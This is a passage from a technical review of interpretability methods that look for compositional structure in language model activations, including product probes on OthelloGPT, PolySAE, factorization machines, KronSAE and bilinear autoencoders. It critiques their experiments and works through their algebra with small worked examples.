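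Much of this saving comes from redundancy in the linear probes rather than from shared structure. Both kinds of probe convert their three scores into probabilities with a softmax, which ignores any constant added to all three. Two directions per square are therefore enough, which would reduce the linear probes to 128·512 = 65,536 parameters. The product probe uses about 14% fewer than that.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary low-rank approximation would do as well. They used a singular value decomposition to keep only the k largest components of the matrix of 192 linear probe directions. With k = 80, which requires about as many parameters as the product probe, accuracy was 85%, and it took k = 120 to reach 99%. They conclude that the product probe found more structure than low rank alone. The comparison favours their probe, though, because it was trained for accuracy, whereas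 truncation keeps the components that contribute most to the weights. Unless the analyst removes them first, these include constants that don't affect the softmax output. A low-rank linear probe trained from scratch would be a fairer baseline.

Multiplying out the parameters gives one effective direction for each square and colour, which Lee and colleagues compared with the separately trained linear probes. With 64 dimensions for squares, the cosine similarities were nearly perfect for all 192 directions, and with 56 dimensions they were still high. They explain in the appendix that the near-perfect match follows from the size of the probe. With 64 dimensions, each square can have its own coordinate, and the product probe is just the linear probes in another form.

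To intervene on the model, Lee and colleagues chose an occupied square and either changed the piece to the other player's or removed it. They computed the corresponding change in B, r_s ⊗ (f_new − f_old), mapped it back to the activation with the pseudo-inverse of M, and added the result at every layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the edited board with almost no errors, even after several edits at once. Adding the ordinary linear probe directions instead worked about as well. With both methods, they tried a range of strengths for each position. The experiment confirms that OthelloGPT uses these directions, but it is not evidence for the factorised description over the list of 192 directions.

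### When the product restricts the fit

Zhang and McCoy's scores and Lee and colleagues' scores are both linear in the activation, because only parameters are multiplied together. Writing the directions as products therefore matters only if it rules out a set of directions that a free list would allow, and a short calculation shows that it often rules out none.

Suppose an additive dictionary has a direction dᵢⱼ for filler i in role j, and that these directions are completely unrelated. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, then for each filler there is a vector gᵢ whose dot product with fᵢ is 1 and with every other filler vector is 0. If the role vectors are also linearly independent, each role has an unbinding vector uⱼ with the same property. Now define W by

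```
W vec(S) = Σᵢⱼ (gᵢᵀ S uⱼ) dᵢⱼ
```

For S = f_k ⊗ r_l, the number in brackets is 1 for filler k in role l and 0 for every other pair, so the result is exactly d_kl. The product model can therefore reproduce any list of directions.

In the running example, with doctor = (2, 1), nurse = (1, 3), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1), the vectors are

```
g_doctor = (3/5, −1/5)        u_agent   = (1, −1)
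g_nurse  = (−1/5, 2/5)        u_patient = (0, 1)
```

Applied to the matrix for "the doctor treated the nurse", they give

```
              agent   patient
doctor          1        0
nurse           0        1
```

and applied to the reversed sentence they give the same table with 0 and 1 exchanged. W can attach any vector it likes to each of the four numbers. It could make "doctor as agent" perpendicular to "doctor as patient", and the model would still write both with the factor (2, 1). The shared factor would then exist only in the notation.

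With linearly independent vectors, a perfect fit requires only that the activation be a bias plus one fixed vector for each role–filler pair. This is still a substantive assumption. It implies, for example, that replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject shifts the activation by the same vector whatever the verb and object. Zhang and McCoy found this to be approximately true in ModernBERT, where such shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The assumption also depends on the role scheme, so a wrong scheme can fit badly. But a dictionary with an unrelated atom for each role–filler pair relies on the same assumption.

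The product becomes a real restriction when there are too few dimensions for the vectors to be independent. To see what it then requires, put all the directions for one filler in one row:

```
              subject                  object
professor     professor as subject     professor as object
teacher       teacher as subject       teacher as object
…             …                        …
```

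Each cell holds a vector, so with activations of length D the table is a matrix with 2D columns. If the role vectors are independent, filler vectors with k dimensions can reproduce the table exactly if and only if its rank is at most k, because each direction is then the role's matrix times the filler's vector. If one filler vector is a weighted sum of others, the same weighted sum must hold in every column. For example, if the vector for "professor" is the average of those for "teacher" and "scientist", then "professor as subject" must be the average of the other two as subjects, and likewise for objects. The rank condition is always met when k is at least the number of fillers. The same reasoning applies to roles after exchanging rows and columns.

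Low rank by itself is weak evidence of sharing. Suppose the subject and object halves of the table each have rank 20, but their arrangements of the words are unrelated. The whole table then has rank 40, and 40-dimensional fillers fit it perfectly even though nothing is shared. If the object directions are instead a single linear transformation of the subject directions, the whole table has rank 20. Comparing the rank of the whole table with the ranks of its halves therefore distinguishes the two cases.

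### The dimensions in the two papers

Zhang and McCoy represented 82 words with 128 filler dimensions for the embedding models and 256 for the language models, and three roles with four role dimensions. These are enough dimensions for the filler vectors and the role vectors to be linearly independent, so the fits test only additivity. The same is true of the digit experiments, which used 64 dimensions each for about 20 fillers and nine roles. For the sentences, the product would start to matter only below 77 filler dimensions, the number of nouns that occur in two roles.

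In this case, an ordinary linear regression is a simpler test of additivity. It predicts the activation from 159 indicators, one per role–word pair, and finds the best additive fit without any products. No encoder can fit the training sentences better. If the regression reached an R² of 0.99 on Qwen3-8B, most of the gap between the encoder's R² and 1 would be a training problem. If it stayed near 0.7, the words would be interacting.

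Lee and colleagues' main probe uses 52 dimensions for 64 squares, which imposes a restriction. At least 12 independent weighted sums of the square vectors must equal zero, and so must the same sums of the corresponding directions for each colour. The two colour dimensions impose no restriction, since two are enough for the softmax.

But the probe only has to give the correct colour the highest score, so it need not match the 192 directions exactly. One of the paper's controls suggests how much error this allows. Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of 64 random vectors, one for the current state of each square. They drew a separate vector for every combination of square and colour, so no two combinations shared a factor. A product probe trained on these codes also reached 99% accuracy. If it used the same 52 dimensions, as seems likely, high accuracy at that size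 is not evidence of shared factors.

The geometry of the square vectors is the paper's better evidence. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its actual neighbours on the board. Distance in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in cosine similarity between pairs of squares, compared with 24% for the random codes. The probe's computation does not fully determine these cosines, because a change in M can cancel a change of coordinates in the square vectors. But the control went through similar training, so the difference probably reflects OthelloGPT's activations. This is evidence about how the squares relate to one another, and it does not show whether a colour has the same representation on every square. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT uses tensor products or keeps squares and colours in separate subspaces.

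### What held-out pairs add

A product model makes a prediction for a pair that was missing from its training data, which a free list of directions cannot do. The prediction can be right only if the directions are related. McCoy and colleagues tested this on artificial models whose structure they knew. Encoders generalised to new pairs when the artificial model bound fillers to roles systematically and failed when it did not.

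With many filler dimensions, however, the training data do not determine the prediction. If the vector for "professor" is independent of the others, one can add the term (g_professorᵀ S u_subject) v to W, for any vector v. The term is zero for every training pair, so the fit does not change, but the predicted direction for "professor as subject" shifts by v. The solution therefore depends on the starting values and on regularisation, and McCoy and colleagues found that a penalty on the weights helped their encoders generalise. This makes success on held-out pairs informative about the activations, but failure may be due to the fitting procedure. The test is cleaner with fewer filler dimensions, because "professor as object" can then determine the filler vector, and the other nouns determine what that vector becomes in subject position.

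In Zhang and McCoy's experiment with withheld nouns, average R² in the embedding models fell only from 97% to 95%. A dictionary with no atom for the missing pair would presumably lose most of that word's contribution, so the encoders must have reused much of what they had learned about the word in its other role. But R² can't show whether they got the role right. If "professor" contributes nearly the same vector as subject and as object, a model that learned only what the two vectors share would also score well. It would help to check whether the prediction for "the professor will see the chef" is closer to that sentence's activation than to the activation for "the chef will see the professor".

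The digit experiment does test order, because the decoder has to output the digits in the right positions. Zhang and McCoy withheld one digit at each of the six positions, and average substitution accuracy was 94% on sequences with at least one withheld digit–position pair. McCoy and colleagues devised a baseline that makes this result less impressive. It assumes that the code shows which digits are present but gives the positions only of those in familiar pairs. If one pair is new, the remaining digit must go in the remaining position. Guessing succeeds with probability 1/n! when there are n new pairs.

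If Zhang and McCoy drew their test sequences at random, about 88% contain exactly one withheld pair, and this strategy would get roughly 93.5% right, ignoring repeated digits. The networks' average of 94% is hardly better. The evidence for systematic binding comes mainly from the simplest recurrent networks, which scored 100% on both tasks, including on the roughly 600 of 5,000 sequences that contain two or more withheld pairs. The LSTMs, a third type of recurrent network, did slightly better than the strategy would, scoring 96% and 95%. The GRUs did worse, scoring 82% for copying and 91% for reversing.

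McCoy and colleagues avoid this difficulty by reporting accuracy separately for each number of new pairs. In all seven language models they tested, encoders for the full-stop activation did far better than the baseline, both on lists of five nouns and on sentences with two clauses. When GPT-OSS-20B produced the answers itself, the encoders clearly beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic. These results are the best evidence so far for the view that language models represent a word in different roles with a shared factor. However, the researchers withheld the pairs only from the encoders, and the networks' own training data included them. A network could represent those pairs systematically and still fail on pairs absent from its training data.

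Lee and colleagues did not hold out any pairs, but their probe would allow it. For example, one could omit every training label for an opponent's piece on square D3, then test the probe on those cases. With 64 square dimensions, the remaining data would not determine the direction for an opponent's piece on D3, but with 52 or fewer, the labels for the square's other two states could largely determine its vector, and the score for an opponent's piece would be a genuine prediction.

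## Adding products of latents to the decoder

A tensor product encoder needs labels for fillers and roles, which most text doesn't have. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) look for products without using labels. They keep the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder and add decoder terms for pairs and triples of active latents. Their main example is "Starbucks". An additive dictionary can have a separate atom for the company, or it can add the atoms for "star" and "coffee", but that sum may not point towards the company. The product term is meant to supply the missing direction when both latents are active.

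### The polynomial decoder

The encoder is the one in the background section, z = σ(Wx + c), with 16,384 latents of which about 64 are active per token. Giving every pair of latents its own direction would take about 134 million vectors. PolySAE therefore compresses the sparse code to a short vector p and takes powers of the entries of p:

```
p = Uᵀz
x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂(p₁², …, p_R²) + λ₃C₃(p₁³, …, p_R³)
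```

U has one row per latent. In GPT-2 Small, p has 768 entries, as many as the activations. The linear term uses all of them, while the quadratic and cubic terms use only the first R, which is 64 for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the other models. The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ map the results back to the activation space, and λ₂ and λ₃ are trained numbers. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

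The columns of U are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. A correction after each training step restores this property, which keeps the entries of p from duplicating one another. The constraint does not limit the ordinary atoms, because C₁ is an unconstrained square matrix and any dictionary can be written as C₁Uᵀ.

For GPT-2 Small, U is the same size as an ordinary decoder. C₁ adds 589,824 parameters, C₂ and C₃ together add 98,304, and λ₂ and λ₃ bring the total added to 688,130, or 2.7% of the autoencoder's parameters. The products account for about a seventh of the added parameters. Training took 108 minutes, compared with 90 for the standard autoencoder.

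### The quadratic term for two latents

Suppose that activations have two entries, that C₁ leaves p unchanged, and that C₂ swaps its two inputs. Let λ₂ be 0.1 and leave out the bias and the cubic term. The row of U for "star" is (0.3, 0.1) and the row for "coffee" is (0.2, −0.1), and each latent has strength 10 when active. Then

```
                 p          squares     reconstruction
star alone      (3, 1)      (9, 1)      (3, 1) + 0.1·(1, 9)   = (3.1, 1.9)
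coffee alone    (2, −1)     (4, 1)      (2, −1) + 0.1·(1, 4)  = (2.1, −0.6)
both            (5, 0)      (25, 0)     (5, 0) + 0.1·(0, 25)  = (5, 2.5)
```

The separate reconstructions add up to (5.2, 1.3), so the combination contributes an extra (−0.2, 1.2). This extra comes from the cross term in the square of a sum, which is 2·3·2 = 12 in (3 + 2)² = 9 + 4 + 12. The quadratic term is also nonzero for "star" alone, so it captures more than interactions. It makes the latent's contribution change nonlinearly with its strength.

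Suppose the dictionary has a third latent, "coffee chain", whose row is (0.5, 0). At strength 10 it gives p = (5, 0) by itself, so the reconstruction is the same as when "star" and "coffee" are active together.

The same is true of the trained models. In all four, Koromilas and colleagues give p as many entries as the activation, so C₁ is square, and a trained square matrix is almost always invertible. If C₁ is invertible, the linear part C₁p determines p, which determines the squares and cubes. PolySAE is then an additive dictionary followed by one fixed polynomial function of the summed atoms. The product for "star" and "coffee" has no parameters of its own. Any other set of latents with the same sum would produce the same correction, so adding the polynomial cannot separate two inputs that have the same sum in an additive dictionary.

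Koromilas and colleagues describe the products as interactions between specific learned features. The algebra supports a weaker description, in which the decoder curves the space of reconstructions in the same way for every combination of latents. This curvature could still be useful, and the encoder, which is trained with the decoder, may learn better latents because of it. A smaller p in the linear term would not make the products more independent, because the squared entries are always a subset of the entries that the linear term uses.

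### Reconstruction and probing

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and standard autoencoders on one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They used three sparsity rules on each model, for twelve comparisons in total: TopK, BatchTopK (which sets the number of active latents for a whole batch instead of each token) and Matryoshka.

PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Rounded to two decimals, its squared error was higher in seven comparisons, equal in two and lower in three, all with Matryoshka. The differences were small, and the language models predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. But PolySAE can represent everything a standard autoencoder can, so if the activations contained large pairwise terms that this decoder could express, its error should have been lower. Raising R above 64 on GPT-2 Small also did not lower the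 error.

For each of six text-classification datasets, the researchers picked the latent whose average activation differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on it alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The main positive result is that PolySAE's average F1 was higher in all twelve comparisons, by about 8 points overall. The researchers also report how much F1 rises when the classifier can use five latents. The following table adds these gains to the single-latent scores and averages over the three sparsity rules.

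| Model | Standard, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Standard, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With a single latent, the advantage is large on the three smaller models. It remains with five latents, though on GPT-2 Small it shrinks to about 4 points. On Gemma-2-2B, the advantage is small with one latent and nearly disappears with five. Most of the single-latent gain on that model comes from Europarl, where the task is to identify the language of a text. The average gain on the other five datasets is 0.7 points.

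PolySAE scores lower in seven of the 72 comparisons on individual datasets, and four of those are on Gemma-2-2B. The largest drop is on Amazon Sentiment with BatchTopK, from 71.1 to 56.4. With TopK, the Amazon Sentiment score falls from 71.8 to 64.5, and the score on Bias in Bios, the occupation task, falls from 69.6 to 64.7.

PolySAE gains less from the extra four latents in nine of the twelve comparisons, which Koromilas and colleagues take as a sign that it concentrates meaning in fewer latents. A smaller gain can also mean a lower final score. On Gemma-2-2B with TopK, PolySAE goes from 68.4 to 77.6 and the standard autoencoder from 67.7 to 84.6. The final scores are worth comparing for anyone who plans to use several latents at once.

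None of these scores measures the products directly, because the classifiers use only z, which the linear encoder computes. The experiment tests whether training with a polynomial decoder produces better single latents. It seems to for the smaller models, but it is not clear that the polynomial is the reason. An ablation on GPT-2 Small started from a decoder with full-rank polynomial terms, then added the low-rank factorisation and finally the orthonormal columns. F1 went from 76.0 to 75.0 to 77.9, compared with 67.1 for a standard TopK autoencoder. All three versions contain products, and the ablation lacks a control with the same U and C₁ but with λ₂ and λ₃ kept at zero throughout training. If that model also scored around 78, the improvement would come from how the linear dictionary is parameterised.

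### Wasserstein distances

Koromilas and colleagues also computed the 1-Wasserstein distance between a latent's activations on the two classes, which is the average distance activation values would have to shift to turn one class's distribution into the other's. PolySAE's distances were larger on every dataset in every comparison, typically by a factor of two to ten. The researchers interpret this as evidence of better-separated classes.

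Doubling every latent doubles the Wasserstein distance without changing how much the classes overlap. The two decoders constrain their weights differently, so their latents may well have different scales. On Amazon Sentiment with Gemma-2-2B and BatchTopK, where F1 falls by almost 15 points, the Wasserstein distance rises from 0.0028 to 0.0102. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation before the comparison would remove the effect of scale.

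### Interaction strength and co-occurrence

To argue that the products capture composition, Koromilas and colleagues computed an interaction strength for each pair of latents in the GPT-2 Small model. It is the length of the vector that the quadratic term assigns to the pair, up to a constant factor:

```
Bᵢⱼ = λ₂ ‖C₂(uᵢ * uⱼ)‖
```

Here uᵢ and uⱼ are the first 64 entries of the two latents' rows in U, and * multiplies them entry by entry. Across a million web texts, the interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with the number of tokens at which both latents were active. The standard autoencoder has no interaction weights, so the paper used the covariance of the two latents instead, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count. The paper concludes that the learned interactions reflect compositional structure and are largely independent of surface statistics.

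The comparison is uneven because covariance is computed from activations, while interaction strength depends only on the decoder's weights. For sparse latents, covariance comes almost entirely from tokens where both latents are active, so it is bound to rise with the number of such tokens. The covariance of PolySAE's own latents would probably follow co-occurrence closely too.

We would also expect a correlation near zero from an untrained decoder, because its rows of U are random and contain no information about the text. The result rules out that the strengths simply reflect the counts, but it doesn't show whether they mean anything. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) warns that the structure of a learned dictionary reflects the assumptions of the method as well as the network. A decoder with product terms will generally have some nonzero ones after training, whatever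 the network does. It would be more persuasive to show that the quadratic term lowers the error more on "Starbucks" than on other tokens where "star" and "coffee" are both active.

### Interpretable pairs

The paper's examples of strong pairs look sensible. Latents for "surgery" and transgender topics are both active in "gender reassignment surgery", latents for "business" and "man" in "businessman", and latents for the suffix "-ers" and administration in "administrators". A cubic example combines latents for "-ing", the stock market and investment in "Investing.com".

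To see how common such pairs are, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 latents with the most total activation, which form about 50 million pairs. Of these, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength. The researchers gave 70,000 of those to GPT-4o-mini, along with the tokens that most activate each latent and sentences in which both latents are active. The model scored from 0 to 1 how strongly each sentence matched the composite concept that the two latents imply. They count the 8,550 pairs (12%) that scored above 0.9 as compositional concepts added to the dictionary.

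The count has no baseline. Both latents are active in the sentences, so a judge can often find both concepts there even if the decoder gives the pair no weight. GPT-4o-mini also isn't told what the product term adds to the activation. Running the same prompt on pairs with negligible strength that occur together as often would show whether 12% is high. If those pairs scored above 0.9 equally often, the 12% would reflect only the individual latents.

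### Steering on 27 concepts

Koromilas and colleagues ran a steering experiment to test whether the learned directions affect GPT-2 Small's output. They chose 27 concepts from their tables of interaction examples and wrote 12 neutral prompts for each, 324 in all. At every token, they added a multiple of dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two latents' ordinary atoms, to the layer 8 activation. They then measured the target word's rank among the model's predictions for the next token.

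Steering with PolySAE's atoms raised the target's rank on 230 prompts and lowered it on three. When results were averaged by concept, PolySAE did better than the standard autoencoder on 21 of 27 concepts, and its mean advantage was 41.5 ranks. For a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, adding PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" atoms led the model to write "Keystone XL". With the standard autoencoder's atoms, the model wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline", and without steering it wrote about the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

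These results concern only the linear atoms, because the vector dᵢ + dⱼ contains no product. Testing the quadratic term would require adding the pair's own vector, λ₂C₂(uᵢ * uⱼ), alone or on top of the sum, and checking whether it changes the output more than a random vector of equal length does. The concepts also come from PolySAE's list of successful examples, which favors PolySAE in the comparison. In many of the printed examples, the standard atoms left the text unchanged, which could happen if their steering vectors were too short. A fair comparison would use steering vectors of the same length for both methods.

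In a related check, the researchers estimated a direction for each concept from 20 sentences with it and 20 without. The average cosine similarity of dᵢ + dⱼ with this direction was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for the standard autoencoder. PolySAE was closer on 11 concepts, the standard autoencoder on two, and they tied on 14. This is a mild problem for the original argument, because if the meaning of "Starbucks" requires a direction outside the span of "star" and "coffee", one would not expect the improvement to appear in the sum of those two atoms.

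### Star times coffee is a conjunction

Koromilas and colleagues cite Smolensky's tensor products as a precedent and describe the interactions as binding in several tables. But Smolensky multiplies a filler by a role, whereas "star" and "coffee" are both fillers, so their product detects only that both are present.

The quadratic term for a pair of latents adds the same vector whenever both are active at the same strengths. According to its abstract, the paper offers a way to distinguish "Starbucks" from the mere co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee", but the quadratic term can't do this if the two latents are as active on a token in "the film star spilled her coffee" as they are on "Starbucks". As with the doctor–nurse sentences, only a difference in the code itself can separate the two cases.

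None of the reported experiments swaps the roles of two features. The classification tasks cover language, topic, occupation, sentiment and programming language, for which the order of the participants hardly matters. PolySAE is therefore a reasonable option for someone who wants better single latents for a small model and has the resources to train both kinds of autoencoder and compare them, but there is no evidence yet that it helps recover who did what to whom. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of the paper.

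### A factorization machine on the latents

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025) describes an earlier autoencoder with products and splits its improvement into linear and interaction parts, a measurement that PolySAE lacks. The paper proposes that networks encode the identity of features and their integration in the same activations. Claflin trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from its latents.

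The second model is a neural factorization machine, which He and Chua (2017), in *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics*, designed for prediction from sparse categorical data. It gives each latent i a vector vᵢ and computes

```
½ [ (Σ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σ (zᵢvᵢ)² ]
```

with all squares taken entry by entry. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only products of different latents, so a single active latent contributes nothing, unlike in PolySAE. With the "star" and "coffee" numbers from above, the result is ½[(25, 0) − (9, 1) − (4, 1)] = (6, −1). A small neural network then processes this vector, and a separate linear part works directly on the latents.

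Together the two parts reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. The linear part accounted for 95.5% of this improvement and the interactions for 4.5%, or about 1% of the original error. If the original decoder had been the best possible linear decoder, adding another linear map of the same latents could not have reduced the error. The large linear share therefore suggests mainly that the original decoder was not well fitted to the codes in this test.

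Training both parts together with the autoencoder reduced the error by 41.3%. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Relative to the standard autoencoder, the linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9% and the interactions alone by 8.6%. Both together reduced it by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

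Claflin's intervention is a more direct test than PolySAE's steering because it changes the interaction part itself. Claflin trained a second autoencoder on the factorization machine's internal vector and, out of 7,500 latents, picked the one that responded most to a two-by-two design of formal or informal and emotional or neutral text. Setting this latent to different values changed the model's preference for four groups of words in a way that was not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence, given that it comes from a single latent chosen from thousands. The texts that activated such latents most strongly did little to help interpret them, since they tended to centre on words such as "that" or on punctuation. Formality and emotion are again both properties of a whole text, so the interaction is a conjunction.

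### Products in the encoder

KronSAE moves the product to the other side of the autoencoder. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents into groups called heads. Each head takes a few dot products with the activation as "bases" and a few more as "extensions", and combines every base u with every extension v:

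```
z = √(u·v)   if u > 0 and v > 0,   otherwise 0
```

The result behaves like a logical AND, and the square root keeps it close in size to u and v. TopK then selects the largest results, and an ordinary additive decoder rebuilds the activation. With four bases and four extensions per head, 16,384 latents need only 8,192 dot products. On the two language models tested, Kurochkin and colleagues could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. KronSAE also tended to have less feature absorption than TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B.

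Kurochkin and colleagues found that combinations of bases and extensions were easier to interpret than the bases and extensions themselves. One base responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual concepts. Combining it with an extension for regional descriptors left only the directions, while an extension for spiritual concepts left only the spiritual sense. In these cases the product narrows an ambiguous signal to one of its meanings. A third extension, for distinctive names and abbreviations, gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither part's description mentions. The label of a KronSAE latent therefore has to come from its own activations, not from the labels of its parts.

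Latents that share a base don't necessarily share a concept either. Cao and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for hierarchies by requiring a child latent to be active only when its parent was. This often paired unrelated concepts, so their Tree SAE adds a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction. KronSAE's decoder has a separate atom for every combination of base and extension. Each atom starts as the sum of its base and extension vectors, but training can then move it anywhere. If one head had "doctor" as a base and "agent" and "patient" as extensions, nothing would keep the atoms for "doctor and agent" and "doctor and patient" related. Both latents could also be active for either of the doctor–nurse sentences.

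## Replacing linear latents with quadratic ones

Each KronSAE latent is the product of two dot products with the activation, but TopK still selects a few latents and the decoder reconstructs the activation itself. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) drops the selection and has the autoencoder reconstruct all products of two entries of the activation. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that one latent can combine several products.

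Their motivation is concepts that do not fit a single direction, rather than binding. A network may represent the values of a concept as points on a curve or surface (a manifold). Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in slides for a talk of the same name, use the days of the week as an example. If the seven days lie on a circle, adding the vectors for "Monday" and "Thursday" gives a point off the circle that does not represent any day. A sparse autoencoder can cover the circle with several atoms, one for each short arc, but nothing in the dictionary shows that these atoms belong together. A single quadratic latent could cover the whole circle.

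### The bilinear autoencoder

In the 2025 version, latent j has two vectors, lⱼ and rⱼ, and multiplies their dot products with the activation:

```
zⱼ = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)
X̂  = z₁ (l₁ ⊗ r₁) + z₂ (l₂ ⊗ r₂) + … + z_k (l_k ⊗ r_k)
```

The target is X = x ⊗ x, the table of all products xᵢxⱼ. The decoder uses the same vectors as the encoder, and Dooms and Gauderis found that giving it separate weights made almost no difference. This gives an additive dictionary for X, although each latent is quadratic in x.

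The reconstruction X̂ is usually not the outer product of any vector with itself, so the autoencoder does not produce a reconstructed activation x̂. Researchers therefore can't simply put the reconstruction back into the language model and check whether its predictions stay about the same, as Koromilas and colleagues did with PolySAE.

For an activation with 1,024 entries, X has more than a million cells, too many to compute for every token. Training avoids this by expanding the squared error:

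```
‖X̂ − X‖² = Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ Kᵢⱼ − 2 Σⱼ zⱼ² + ‖x‖⁴        Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ · lⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ)
```

The expansion works because the dot product of two outer products is the product of two ordinary dot products. The right-hand side depends only on the latents, the weights and the length of x. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of latents, but processing K in blocks avoids storing all of it.

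To make the latents sparse, Dooms and Gauderis add a penalty on their density. For one latent's values z on a batch of n tokens, this is

```
density = (‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)
```

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. On four tokens, the values (6, 0, 0, 0) have density 0 and (3, 3, 3, 3) have density 1. Doubling all the values changes nothing, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent. The 2026 version first subtracts an offset that each latent learns. On layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, the penalty lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse.

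This penalty makes each latent selective across tokens, but it does not limit how many latents are active on one token. When Dooms and Gauderis tried a TopK rule on the products, they had to keep more than 500 latents per token to get competitive reconstructions. This may be partly because the target, X, can contain many more products than x has atoms. If x is a sum of 32 atoms, X contains 32 squares and 496 cross terms between pairs, or 528 in all.

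### An example that one ReLU latent cannot match

Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 if the doctor comes first in the sentence and −1 if the nurse does. The second is 1 for the active voice and −1 for the passive. The latent with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂:

```

x          z
the doctor treated the nurse            ( 1,  1)      1
the nurse was treated by the doctor     (−1, −1)      1
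the nurse treated the doctor            (−1,  1)     −1
the doctor was treated by the nurse     ( 1, −1)     −1
```

The quadratic latent is positive exactly when the doctor is the agent. No ReLU latent, max(0, w·x + c), can be active on the top two sentences and zero on the bottom two. The activations of the top two sentences are opposites, as are those of the bottom two, so w·x + c averages to c over each pair. If the latent is active on both top sentences, c must be positive, so the latent is also active on at least one of the bottom two. An ordinary sparse autoencoder therefore needs two latents to cover the sentences in which the doctor is the agent.

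In this example, the latent is positive in two opposite quadrants of the plane and negative in the other two. Other choices of l and r tilt and widen these regions. Dooms and Gauderis describe the regions of strong activation as cone-like. These regions have no sharp edge because nothing sets small values to zero.

The latent also has the same value at x and −x. This saves a latent if both ends of a direction stand for the same concept. If they stand for opposite concepts, the autoencoder can't distinguish them, because x ⊗ x is the same table for both.

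Dooms and colleagues prove that quadratic latents are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions, but this is not a reason to expect sparser codes, because the proof in effect uses a different threshold for each. For random activations of length 1 with 1,024 entries, they compare how often (w·x)² and w·x exceed 0.5, and find a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶. The square exceeds 0.5 only when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If both latents had the same threshold for the size of w·x, the quadratic one would be active twice as often, because it also responds to negative values.

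### Sums of products

A weighted sum of quadratic latents is again a quadratic form, so one matrix W describes it completely:

```
z = Σⱼ Cⱼ (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x) = xᵀ W x
```

The level sets of a quadratic latent z, the points where z has a given value, are quadric surfaces centred on the origin. In two dimensions, x₁² + 4x₂² is constant along ellipses and x₁² − 4x₂² is constant along hyperbolas. In higher dimensions, these become ellipsoids and hyperboloids. A rank-two matrix is enough to capture the plane of a circle, and a rank-three matrix the space of a sphere.

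Dooms and colleagues describe the sum of two squares as a detector for the conjunction of two directions, but it behaves more like "or". The form x₁² + x₂² is 4 at (2, 0), where only one direction is present, and 2 at (1, 1), where both are. The product x₁x₂ is 0 and 1 at these points, so it does detect the conjunction. Written in squares, it is a difference:

```
x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²
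```

An analyst who looks for conjunctions in W should therefore look for a positive and a negative square together.

The two papers find composite latents in different ways. Dooms and Gauderis pass 16,384 products through a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures, given by a matrix D. The entries of DᵀD show which products the autoencoder mixes together. Dooms and Gauderis look for rows of DᵀD with several entries of similar size, and combine the ten largest entries of such a row into one weighted latent. They then take three directions for a plot from the eigenvectors of this latent's matrix, which are the perpendicular axes along which its quadratic form is a sum of squares with no cross terms.

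The 2026 paper makes the grouping part of training. It builds 8,192 latents from a shared pool of 16,384 products and allows only 0.1% of the mixing weights to be nonzero, or about 16 products per latent on average. Most of these composite latents are well described by five dimensions or fewer. The limit on the weights accounts for at least part of this, because latents without it had nearly full rank.

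### Reconstruction in small language models

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions of the autoencoder on the even-numbered layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Atomic latents each use one product, composite latents use the sparse mixtures, and fully quadratic latents can mix all the products. The fully quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. Results on Gemma-3-1B were similar. On Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations are twice as wide as Qwen's, all the autoencoders did much worse.

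They conclude that many concepts extend over several dimensions, but plain sums of one-dimensional features could produce the same ordering. If x = a + b, then

```
x ⊗ x = a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b + a ⊗ b + b ⊗ a
```

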